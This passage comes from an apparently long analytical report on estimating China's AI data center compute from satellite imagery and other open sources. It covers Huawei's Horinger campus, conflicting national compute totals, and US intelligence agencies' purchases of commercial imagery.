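| 6 (South) | February 2028 | 135 MW | 37,000 | Under construction; reported room for 100,000 chips |

Moving fans leave colored "ghosts" because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. A turning blade appears in a different place in each color, while the rest of the roof lines up. On March 5, 2026, Building 1 had vapor above some of its towers, while Building 4 had none and still had a crane standing over it. The two buildings had the same weather that day, so an analyst can learn more from comparing them than from either observation alone. Parked cars are the weakest of the three signs. The Federation of American Scientists notes that vehicles show little more than that staff are probably on site, and some may belong to construction workers.

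Epoch AI does not treat moving fans alone as proof that a data center is running. According to its *Meta Huntsville*, a few fans at that American site showed the same ghosts, but Epoch AI still recorded the site's power as zero because construction seemed to be in its final phase. Crews presumably test some fans before the servers arrive. At Horinger, Epoch AI waited until the outside of each building also looked finished before counting it as running.

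None of these signs shows how many servers are running. That matters most for Building 5, which accounts for about half of the campus's estimated compute. The evidence that it is running comes from a single image, taken on August 18, that shows fans spinning on some of its cooling towers. Epoch AI counted the whole 83 MW from that date. If Huawei was still installing servers that month, the total was too high at the time, though it may be correct now.

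Building 5 also has nearly twice the estimated power of Building 4, which is in the same zone and looks nearly identical. The difference presumably comes from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* marks the cooling units on the pictures, so readers can look for the difference themselves.

Cottier and Bye assigned chips to each of the three buildings based on what Huawei was selling four months before that building started up, a slightly longer delay than Epoch AI usually assumes. In early 2025 Huawei was selling both the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, so they assigned some of each to Building 1. They assigned only the 910C to the later buildings. Their estimate came to about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which use an average of about 1,500 watts of IT power per chip. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs amount to about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to roughly 81,000.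 The 0.76 matches the share of filled racks only by coincidence.

Building 6 has no finished roof to examine, so Epoch AI started from a report that the building can hold 100,000 chips. It assumed that they would be a version of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 and again applied the 76% rate. To estimate the starting date, it averaged the construction time of earlier buildings at Horinger, about two years, with the 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu. Its timeline gives the date as February 17, 2028, which is far more precise than the evidence allows.

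### How large the errors are

In two cases Epoch AI learned the true capacity of a site's cooling equipment, and its estimates were nearly perfect. In others it could compare the model's estimate only with a second estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the largest error was originally worse and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. Another analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site with 100 MW would get an estimate between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five.

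Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. Evaporating water removes much more heat than blowing air, so the mistake inflated the estimated capacity of every fan. The researchers caught it because 1.5 GW was far too much for a building of that size, but a mistake that turned 45 MW into 80 MW at Horinger would not have looked strange.

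The best protection against error is a second kind of evidence. For OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on the site's power, including its substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. With only one source, it could have been wrong by almost 30% and had no way of knowing.

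Horinger has fewer sources, and more of the steps depend on assumptions. The table shows roughly how the estimate of 81,000 H100e would change if only one step were wrong.

| Step | What it rests on | The estimate if that step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which buildings are running | The images | 41,000 if Building 5 had not really started |
| Heat removed per cooling unit | Product specifications | 58,000 or 113,000 if wrong by a factor of 1.4 |
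| Share of racks filled | A reported rate for the whole New Area | 53,000 at 50%; 107,000 at 100% |
| Power per chip | Specifications and assumed overheads | 72,000 at 1,700 watts instead of 1,500 |
| Type of chip | Sales estimates and an assumed delay | About 117,000 if they were Nvidia H100s |

The scenario in the last row is unlikely, since Huawei would hardly fill its flagship campus with a competitor's chips. The row assumes about 1,450 watts of IT power per H100, including the rest of the server and the network. The round figure of 1,000 H100s per megawatt leaves out part of that power and would give 170,000 H100s. The share of filled racks is more uncertain because it covers every operator in the New Area, and a new AI hall could easily be fuller or emptier than the average.

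Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which is wider than the error in IT power alone would produce. If errors in power follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.4 at 80% confidence becomes about 1.54 at 90%, and the interval would run from about 53,000 to 125,000. The other steps must account for the extra width. The top of the published interval equals Epoch AI's central projection for the campus in early 2028, so the uncertainty about Horinger's capacity today is as large as the capacity of two more buildings.

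Some conclusions hold despite an error of this size. Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Even at 141,000 H100e, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's estimated compute. A ranking of Chinese campuses of similar size would be much less reliable.

### Whether the method works as well in China

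Cooling towers work the same way in China as in the United States, and the core of the cooling model comes from product specifications rather than from American buildings. But most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, so the reference cases used to check the model probably are too, and its error figures may be too optimistic for China.

Permits account for much of the difference between the Omaha and Horinger estimates. In Omaha, a document gave the flow of water through the cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings among its sources for that site, whereas the Horinger estimate uses company disclosures. Chinese authorities publish some useful notices, such as the completion filing for Building 2, but knowing that a building is complete does not help an analyst tell one kind of cooling unit from another.

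Huawei's servers also differ from the Nvidia system behind the factor of 1.74. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a Huawei system built from 910C chips that uses only optical links, with 14 transceivers per chip, and delivers 2.6 times less computing per watt than its Nvidia rival. Because transceivers need power, if Epoch AI used its standard factor at Horinger, it may have allowed too little power for the network and counted too many chips.

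Epoch AI's capital cost estimate for Horinger, $6.4 billion, deserves even less weight. The institute multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt at every site, regardless of the chips used or local wages, so the figure is just the power estimate converted to dollars and doesn't reflect Chinese prices.

One confirmed chip count or cooling specification from a large Chinese site would do more to settle the question than another American permit.

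### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, the number and type of chips and the power consumption are all difficult to determine from an image.

They are still right about the chips, which Cottier and Bye had to infer from sales estimates. Their point about power is weaker now that the cooling model gives a usable range. For xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Epoch AI's estimates ran from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW.

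Substations can also help analysts estimate a site's power supply. The Memphis utility had published a picture that labeled one of the site's substations as a future 150 MW facility. A third substation was about the same size, so an analyst could infer that it would also supply about 150 MW, which was consistent with the utility's later statements. But that inference relied on a figure the utility had chosen to publish. The comparison is even harder in China, where many substations are inside buildings.

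The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite images cannot show chips, but argues that they can still verify construction independently and support broad estimates of capacity. Its main example is Khazna's data center in Ajman, where it compared the company's announcements with free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

Khazna announced the project on October 15, 2024, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, which confirms that work had begun. The company also said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, which was ambitious because most data centers take 18 to 30 months. The April 2025 press release with the premature claim about the steel gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. The foundations were still unfinished in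 that month's image, so anyone who had seen it would already have expected a delay.

The Ajman case is good evidence that images can correct a company's schedule, but it provides much less evidence about compute. The 100 MW capacity is Khazna's own figure, and the pictures of foundations and roofs could not confirm it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments should track chips rather than data centers, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Treaty inspectors might be able to track them, but outside analysts have no access to the factories and have to estimate chip sales. Those estimates also don't show where the chips went.

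Analysts can check a chip count based on images against estimates of chip sales. Cottier and Bye compared their count for Horinger with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. The campus would have used about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the largest sites in China. The check is loose, since 5% or 20% would also have seemed plausible, but it would have exposed an error as large as the one at Fairwater.

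## Who maps China's data centers, and do their results agree?

Nobody outside China has published a complete list of the country's data centers. Several groups have counted part of China's computing power, using sources that include satellite images, leases, Chinese press releases, chip sales and the number of questions people put to chatbots. Their headline numbers seem to contradict each other. Much of the conflict arises because the groups counted different things, but some real disagreement remains.

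### Who does the counting

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that lets anyone reuse its data for free and also sells custom research and advice. Its list now covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, but few of them are Chinese. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, only three of the 86 sites listed in September 2026 were in China, because so little there can be verified from open sources. Epoch AI has no obvious reason to make China look strong or weak, but its choice of sites is biased toward big campuses with visible cooling equipment, where its method works best. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also describes an older database of more than 500 GPU clusters, in which the institute anonymized the Chinese entries.

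SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose staff toured a campus in Ulanqab, sells its data. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) introduced the firm's model of the Chinese market in September. The model tracks more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators, with a total capacity of more than 24 GW. Paying customers get a construction schedule for every facility through 2032 and the names of tenants, building by building. The article is a free preview that also advertises the model, so the firm has a commercial interest in its claims that China's building boom has gone largely unmeasured abroad and that the market relies on "lazy assumptions". On the other hand, customers who invest based on these numbers have good reason to complain about mistakes, although the public never hears those complaints.

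Strider, a company that sells strategic intelligence, published *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that aims to strengthen American competitiveness in AI. Strider searched Chinese sources for facilities described as "intelligent computing centers" or supercomputing centers. It found 207 that belonged to Chinese organizations, of which 106 were operational and 101 had only been announced. Their combined capacity was more than 750 EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

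Much of that report traces links between data centers and the Chinese military. Strider found that 88 of the 856 organizations involved, counting parent companies, had ties to the military, the defense industry or entities under US restrictions. Both partners want Washington to act with more urgency, and a large total helps their case. The executive summary calls 750 EFLOPS "well above official targets", but the report mentions only later that many of the sites may take five to ten years to reach full capacity. It also gives inconsistent counts of the sites included in the total, 184 in one place and 170 in another.

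RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government, approached the question through chip manufacturing. Its commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips, for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export restrictions. RAND estimated that these dies were equivalent to about 1 million H100s. A large number supports the commentary's argument that American enforcement has failed repeatedly, but the estimate is consistent with ChinaTalk's figures. A Huawei Ascend 910B contains one such die and is equivalent to about 0.34 H100e in those figures, so 3 million dies would come to about 1 million. Most of the dies may since have gone into finished chips. The 910C contains two dies, so the chips that Cottier and Bye say Huawei had sold by March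 2026 would have used about 2.4 million of TSMC's dies, if TSMC made them all.

ChinaTalk published two national estimates by two authors. For the supply side, Aqib Zakaria added up four sources of chips:

| Source of compute | Estimate in H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
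| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Such a total is fragile, as the smuggling estimate shows. Zakaria estimated that 240,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025, then raised the figure to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to identify their customers to the US government, mainly because the figure for rented chips is large and uncertain.

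On the demand side, Nick Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, video generators, surveillance systems and other uses would keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Deployed chips handle requests only about 55% of the time, so China would need some 431,000 for this work. Training requires another 128,000, bringing the minimum to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as the supply-side figure.

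The two authors worked independently, but the match proves little. Corvino chose 20% from a plausible range of 10% to 30%, which would give totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e. The last step also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run. Averaged over the whole year, training occupies about 34,000 H100e, so about 271,000 are working at any moment. If those are 20% of the fleet, the total is about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

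Journalists find information that datasets lack, though it is mostly local. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reported that Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, with total investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion). That would pay for almost 2 GW at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses. But city governments compete for investors, and such totals usually include money that companies have promised but not yet spent.

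An AFP team visited a Huawei complex in southwest China that was built to look like a European town. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) calls it Huawei's largest data center, while Cottier and Bye call Horinger Huawei's flagship AI data center. Both descriptions can be right, because a very large data center can hold few AI chips.

Independent mappers have even less information to work with. *Design Studio*, a student project on the data centers of Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, found that on global mapping platforms, areas around some facilities were blurred and streets did not line up with the images. The Chinese service Baidu Maps often showed locations more accurately but gave little information about what was there. Some Chinese websites and databases did not open from abroad.

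### What the totals count

China publishes totals of its own. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official figure of 788 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2025. Officials have targets to meet, which gives them a reason to count generously. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026), a market research firm's blog post and a much less reliable source, puts the capacity of all Chinese data centers at roughly 40 GW.

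| Source | Published figure | What it covers | Rough value in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues (SemiAnalysis), September 2026 | Over 24 GW, 1,000+ facilities | Existing data centers of every kind | The AI share is not yet public |
| Raymond, June 2026 | About 40 GW | Installed data centers of every kind | As above |
| Strider and SCSP, sites announced before March 2025 | Over 750 EFLOPS | AI data centers, running and announced | 760,000, of which 350,000 running |
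| Chinese government, June 2025, cited by Tao | 788 EFLOPS | AI computing | 800,000 |
| RAND, May 2025 | About 1 million H100s | Dies that TSMC made for Huawei | 1 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | 558,000 to 2.8 million H100e | The minimum needed, and the whole fleet at 20% utilization | Same |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | 2.8 million H100e | Chips in China and chips rented abroad | Same |
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | 46% of world AI compute (90% interval 30% to 79%) | Coverage of its worldwide list | Not a Chinese total |

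Strider's 750 is close to the government's 788, but comparing them properly requires converting both to H100e. The official figure is for 16-bit (FP16) operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ of these per second, about half its 8-bit speed, so one EFLOPS equals roughly 1,000 H100s and 788 EFLOPS equals about 800,000.

But only about 350 of Strider's 750 EFLOPS were running, and Strider often could not tell which number format a data center had used. If those are also 16-bit figures, the running total is about 350,000 H100e, less than half of the official number. If every site had instead reported its speed on 32-bit numbers, Strider and SCSP's rule of thumb would double the running total to 700 EFLOPS and close most of the gap. The official figure may also include AI chips in places that aren't called "intelligent computing centers". So the two sources may agree or may differ by a factor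 of two, and we can't tell which from the headline numbers.

Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, which is too much for number formats to explain. The most likely cause is that some estimates cover all data centers and others only those for AI. ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate puts about 1.8 million H100e inside China, excluding rented chips. At Horinger's ratio of about 480 H100e per megawatt, those would need about 3.8 GW of IT power, less than a sixth of SemiAnalysis's 24 GW for China's data centers. Mixing the two kinds of estimate also distorts comparisons with the United States. China's 24 GW is more than 40% of the 56 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to reach by the end of 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that China has received only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022.

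Counting planned projects inflates the totals further. SemiAnalysis leaves out about 20 GW of projects with a delivery date and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Adding them would give 74 GW, about 19 times the rough figure for AI chips now in China. Either number could appear in a headline as China's data center capacity.

Smaller differences in measurement add to the disagreement. Epoch AI's 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power but 20.4 GW of total facility power, and their average consumption is typically only 60% to 80% of capacity. Even for a single building, the estimated number of chips depends on the number format. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* repeats a statement that a data center in Xinjiang with 24,000 petaFLOPS (24 EFLOPS) equals about 12,000 H100s. That is correct for 8-bit arithmetic, but if the officials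 were using 16-bit figures, the equivalent is about 24,000 H100s.

Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy in China's data centers alongside a shortage of capacity for AI. They attribute this to Chinese developers building first for many small customers and only later for a few enormous ones. Presumably many of the older halls lack the power and cooling that AI servers need. Analysts will overestimate how fast China can expand if they count vacant space as room for AI chips, and underestimate it if they take the vacancies as proof of weak demand.

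A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a newer official figure, from a speech on a Chinese government website, that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. At 16 bits this is about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million inside China. But it is also twice the official figure for June, which is hard to explain. An increase of 800,000 H100e in six months would nearly equal all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count, so part of the increase is probably due to a change in what officials counted. The research firm IDC had expected only 1,037 EFLOPS by then, according to Tao.

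Estimates of China's share of world AI compute agree more closely. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives about 11%, measured in gigawatts, and Tao cites an estimate of roughly 15%. ChinaTalk's numbers work out to about 9%, excluding rented chips. But these estimates are hardly independent. The first two come from Epoch AI, and ChinaTalk took its world total and Huawei chip counts from the same institute. The Federation of American Scientists study of satellite images also builds on Epoch AI's work, and its author contributed to the institute's data center project. If Epoch AI has misjudged Huawei's sales, several estimates are wrong in the same direction.

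### Envision's "world's largest" campus

On August 6, 2026, the Chinese green technology company Envision announced that its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab had started operating. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) reported that the facility supported 1 million GPUs and had a planned capacity of 2 GW. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gave its designed computing power as 1 million petaFLOPS. The Chinese state owns both outlets, and Envision was promoting a plan to build 5 GW of such campuses in deserts around the world.

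The plan is internally consistent. At Horinger's average of 1,500 watts per chip, a million chips would need 1.5 GW of IT power, which fits within 2 GW once cooling is added. But the site would not be the largest in the world by compute. One million petaFLOPS equals about 1 million H100e if measured at 16 bits, or half that if measured at 8 bits. Epoch AI now estimates the capacity of Colossus 2, in Tennessee, at 1,475,000 H100e. Envision could still claim the most chips, since Colossus 2 would need only about 590,000 of Nvidia's newer chips to reach its total.

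The operating part of Envision's campus is far smaller than the plan. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists the campus as newly operational on November 1, almost three months after the announcement, with 118 MW and 48,000 H100e. That is about 60% of Horinger's compute and 3% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's power estimates can easily be off by 40%, but this one would have to be too low by a factor of 30 for the campus to be the world's largest today.

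Envision's press release may have been more cautious than the headlines. w.media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives 1 million petaFLOPS and 1 million chips as the totals "when fully built", but Global Times and China Daily both reported the facility as complete. Envision also claims that the site can generate more AI output than any other, which satellites cannot verify.

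Cottier and Bye's search also contradicts the idea of a giant data center in Ulanqab. They looked broadly across China's main data center hubs and examined several leading candidates in depth. They judged only two of those candidates likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: a campus in Ulanqab owned by the data center company VNET, and Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China.

Even this short ranking is unstable. According to its log, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on November 6, the day it published the full Horinger study. The power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW, but Epoch AI now assumes a different mix of chips, including 83,600 of Nvidia's much weaker H20s. Wuhu still exceeds Horinger in power but has fallen well behind in estimated compute.

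That leaves VNET's campus ahead, at 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) relies on weaker evidence than the Horinger estimate. Epoch AI assumed each VNET building was running three months after its structure was finished, whereas at Horinger it counted a building as running only once images showed moving fans. Both 53,000 and 123,000 fall inside the 90% interval for Horinger, so these three campuses could easily rank in a different order.

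### Small sites and hidden tenants

The Envision and VNET campuses, Wuhu and Horinger together have about 305,000 H100e. That is only about a sixth of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated was in China, and China has added chips since that estimate. Epoch AI's coverage of China is therefore well below its worldwide coverage of 46%, unless its list includes several more Chinese sites of similar size.

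Some of the missing compute is probably in sites too small to notice in satellite images. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Strider's list gives a capacity for 94 operational sites, with an average of about 3,700 petaFLOPS, or 3,800 H100e at 16 bits. At Horinger's ratio, a site of that size would draw about 8 MW. This is just under Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit for reliable detection, so a satellite survey could miss it. Searching Chinese texts works better than satellite imagery for finding these facilities, even though the texts exaggerate.

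Identifying who owns the chips is a separate problem, and it is no easier for larger buildings. On October 30, Epoch AI changed the listed owner of the chips at VNET's campus from VNET to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and marked the new entry "speculative". Epoch AI's compute estimate assumes the chips are Huawei 910Cs, so it could also change if ByteDance uses different ones there.

ByteDance is hard to follow because it is privately held and rents nearly all of its data center space. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it occupies about a fifth of China's delivered capacity, which would be nearly 5 GW. Company filings show only part of this, because the two Chinese data center landlords with US stock listings, VNET and GDS, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 on. SemiAnalysis says its paid model identifies the tenants of individual buildings.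 If those identifications are accurate, they give the best available answer to who controls China's compute, but the public can't check them.

### Compute rented abroad

Chips in other countries make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's supply-side total. Zakaria built that part of the estimate from known projects, tender documents and news reports, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle, and no satellite image could show that the cluster's customer is Chinese.

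SemiAnalysis approached the same question through leases. It expects the overseas capacity that large Chinese companies lease to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW today. That is roughly compatible with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e, which would need about 0.9 GW at Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, or 1.5 GW if all the chips were H100s. SemiAnalysis's figure excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, which ChinaTalk tried to include.

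Forecasts made this fall may already be out of date. In October the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China's remote access to foreign chips would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Three weeks later the US government restricted that access.

People also disagree about whether Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs. Zakaria thought they probably could not, because of delays in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that distance is no real obstacle and that Chinese rules on exporting user data matter more. The reader has the better argument, because during training the chips exchange data mainly with each other, inside the same data center, and the developer giving the instructions can be far away. The allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in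 Thailand, if true, would show that such training runs are possible.

Rented chips also make national totals hard to compare. A cluster in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company counts toward Malaysia on a map of buildings, perhaps toward the United States in a table of chip owners, and toward China in ChinaTalk's estimate. Adding totals from different sources can therefore count it three times. Cloud companies could resolve much of this confusion with their customer records. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say.

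## What do intelligence agencies buy, and what can they see that outsiders cannot?

The US government buys satellite images from the same companies as outside analysts do. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys most of the commercial images that American intelligence and military users need. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) works out what those users need to see and buys finished analysis, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). NGA's own analysts study the commercial images alongside those from NRO's secret satellites.

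### How NRO buys images

The NRO's main program for buying photographs is the Electro-Optical Commercial Layer (EOCL). Breaking Defense's *US cuts to commercial space imagery could endanger long-term health of industry* (2025) reports that the program began in 2022 with contracts for Maxar (now Vantor), BlackSky and Planet. It is due to run until 2032. Defense Daily's undated article *10,000 “Operationally Relevant” Commercial EO Images Provided to NGA Per Week* reports that the companies were delivering about 50,000 raw image files a week and that NGA analysts used about a fifth of them.

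The NRO's budget is secret, so the known figures come from the press. Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025) puts the agency's commercial purchases at about $400 million a year. That is about 0.5% of the $81.9 billion the government requested for national intelligence for fiscal 2027, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

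In 2025 the Trump administration considered cutting EOCL from $300 million a year to $200 million, according to Defense One (2025). Its budget request for fiscal 2026 left out money for a commercial radar program. Breaking Defense's *Commercial ISR satellite operators petition Congress to reverse NRO cuts* (2025) reported that six companies asked Congress to reverse the cuts. In September the House Intelligence Committee voted to restore the funding for photographs, but the final amount is classified. In August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee was still worried about low funding and complained that NRO's purchases poorly matched NGA's requirements.

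These budget disputes also matter to outside analysts. Vantor, BlackSky and Planet count on the government as a customer, and critics of the cuts warned of serious damage to the industry. If the companies launched fewer satellites as a result, think tanks would have fewer images to choose from.

Radar is still part of the government's plans. *Capella Space, ICEYE US & Umbra Lab Receive NRO Radar Commercial Augmentation Contracts* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NRO chose three companies for follow-on radar contracts in August 2026. NRO has also hired HawkEye 360, which detects radio signals from orbit (Aviation Week, *NRO Awards Operational Commercial RF Contract To HawkEye 360*). Radio signals help find ships and military radars, but they probably reveal little about a data center, which sends its data through cables.

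More agencies may soon buy commercial imagery. Defense Daily's *New Electro-Optical Commercial Services Program Advised by Senate Defense Appropriators* describes a proposal for a new imagery program with at least $100 million a year from fiscal 2027. The Space Force also buys commercial surveillance. *NRO, NGA & Space Force ISR Turf War Explained* (Collins, 2026) attributes the Space Force's dispute with NRO and NGA over who may buy it to unclear boundaries between the three.

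### What NGA buys through Luno

Luno, NGA's main program for buying analysis, pays companies for finished products, such as an alert that something has changed at a site. Its first part, Luno A, covers economic and environmental activity and military capabilities around the world, and NGA chose ten companies to compete for its orders (NGA, 2024). The second, Luno B, covers similar topics plus geopolitical and illegal activity, and 13 companies compete for its orders (NGA, 2025). BlackSky, Maxar and the American arm of Airbus are in both groups.

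NGA may spend up to $490 million on the two contracts over five years. The program that Luno A replaced, Economic Indicator Monitoring, was worth $60 million, according to Via Satellite (2024). By July 2025, NGA had placed six orders worth $70.8 million (NGA, 2025), about 14% of the maximum but already more than the old program was worth.

BlackSky won the largest order, $24.4 million to detect aircraft, ships, ground equipment and railcars, as well as changes at chosen places. Ursa Space Systems won $21 million to track changes and movement with automated models. Sandra Auchter, the head of NGA's commercial operations, said 85 to 90 percent of the Luno contracts awarded so far use some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

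A program that monitors economic activity could easily include data centers. But software that finds railcars can't tell an air-cooled condenser from a cooling tower, and Epoch AI made a large error over that distinction at Microsoft's Fairwater site. Someone would have to train a model to do this or inspect the roofs themselves. The images would be affordable, since a year of monthly archive pictures of 50 campuses could cost less than 1% of BlackSky's order.

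NGA plans to buy from more companies. It has set up a Rapid Capabilities Office to speed up purchases, according to Executive Gov's *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics*. The agency's deputy director, Brett Markham, said private firms now drive most of the progress in computer vision and data analysis.

### Why an agency with secret satellites buys commercial images

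Secret satellites are scarce. NGA's guide to its capabilities describes them as unrivaled for the hardest problems and says the agency reserves them for priority requirements. Photographing a half-built data center in Inner Mongolia would take up time they could spend on missile bases and warships. The site also changes slowly and is visible in commercial images, so it is a poor use of a secret satellite. When Representative Seth Moulton opposed the 2025 cuts, he argued more generally that commercial images free the best satellites for work that only they can do.

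Commercial images also reach far more people. In *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*, Markham (2026) told Congress that one NGA web service gives more than 400,000 users access to commercial images, and that it delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025, an average of about 800 per user. At 50,000 files a week, companies would supply only about 2.6 million new images a year, so the total presumably counts the same images many times and includes older ones from the archive.

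NGA also buys from companies because, it says, working with them helps it deliver intelligence faster, and unclassified products are easy to share with allies. After reports in October 2025 that debris may have struck a Chinese astronaut capsule, NGA ordered commercial pictures of China's space station and bought an analysis that it could distribute widely. A picture from a secret satellite might have been sharper, but releasing it could have revealed to China what the satellite can do.

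The benefits of sharing were clearest before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western companies published images of Russian forces near the border, so the US government could warn of an attack without asking the public to trust secret evidence. Officials could also use a picture of a Chinese data center as public evidence, but their argument would depend on what is inside the building, which the picture can't show.

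NGA has also published research openly on a website called Tearline. Universities and other outside partners wrote the studies from satellite images and public records. This model would work well for studying data centers, because the partners can explain their methods and readers can check them. But none of the estimates of Chinese compute discussed earlier came from Tearline.

### Whether NGA tracks foreign AI data centers

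No public document shows NGA tracking foreign AI data centers. Markham's testimony covers ships, disaster relief, space stations and AI tools for finding military objects, but not data centers. The published descriptions of Luno orders don't mention them either. NGA's guide lists "economic issues" among the threats and challenges its analysts monitor, along with nuclear weapons and treaty verification. The agency has said elsewhere that it follows global supply chains. Foreign data centers could fall under either category.

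The agency may still be tracking the subject. An intelligence agency has little reason to announce its targets, and Congress gives many of its instructions in secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026 says that classification prevents the committees from disclosing many of their decisions on funding and policy. Given how much attention Washington pays to Chinese AI, at least one agency has probably looked at Horinger. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone keeps a regular count of China's compute, how good that count is, or whether NGA leads the work.

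### What law and policy require on foreign AI

Public instructions to the agencies have become more specific since 2024, but the ones that are law still say little about compute.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Directive from President Biden | A review of intelligence priorities, to spot foreign threats to the American AI industry |
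| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Trump administration policy | Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects; closer monitoring of where chips are diverted |
| Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 | Law since December 2025 | A strategy for intelligence on important new technologies; one manager for collection on China |
| Senate bill for fiscal 2027 | Passed committee in May 2026 | An intelligence assessment before the US licenses exports of AI technology |
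| House bill for fiscal 2027 | Passed committee in July 2026 | Better use and sharing of open-source intelligence, with figures on its cost |

The 2024 memorandum was mainly about keeping the United States ahead in AI, using AI for national security and governing it safely. One part dealt with protecting the American AI industry from foreign spies. The memorandum also required an economic assessment of the industry's competitive position, with computing resources and electricity as possible topics. Officials could hardly judge that position without some idea of what China has, but the memorandum did not require a count.

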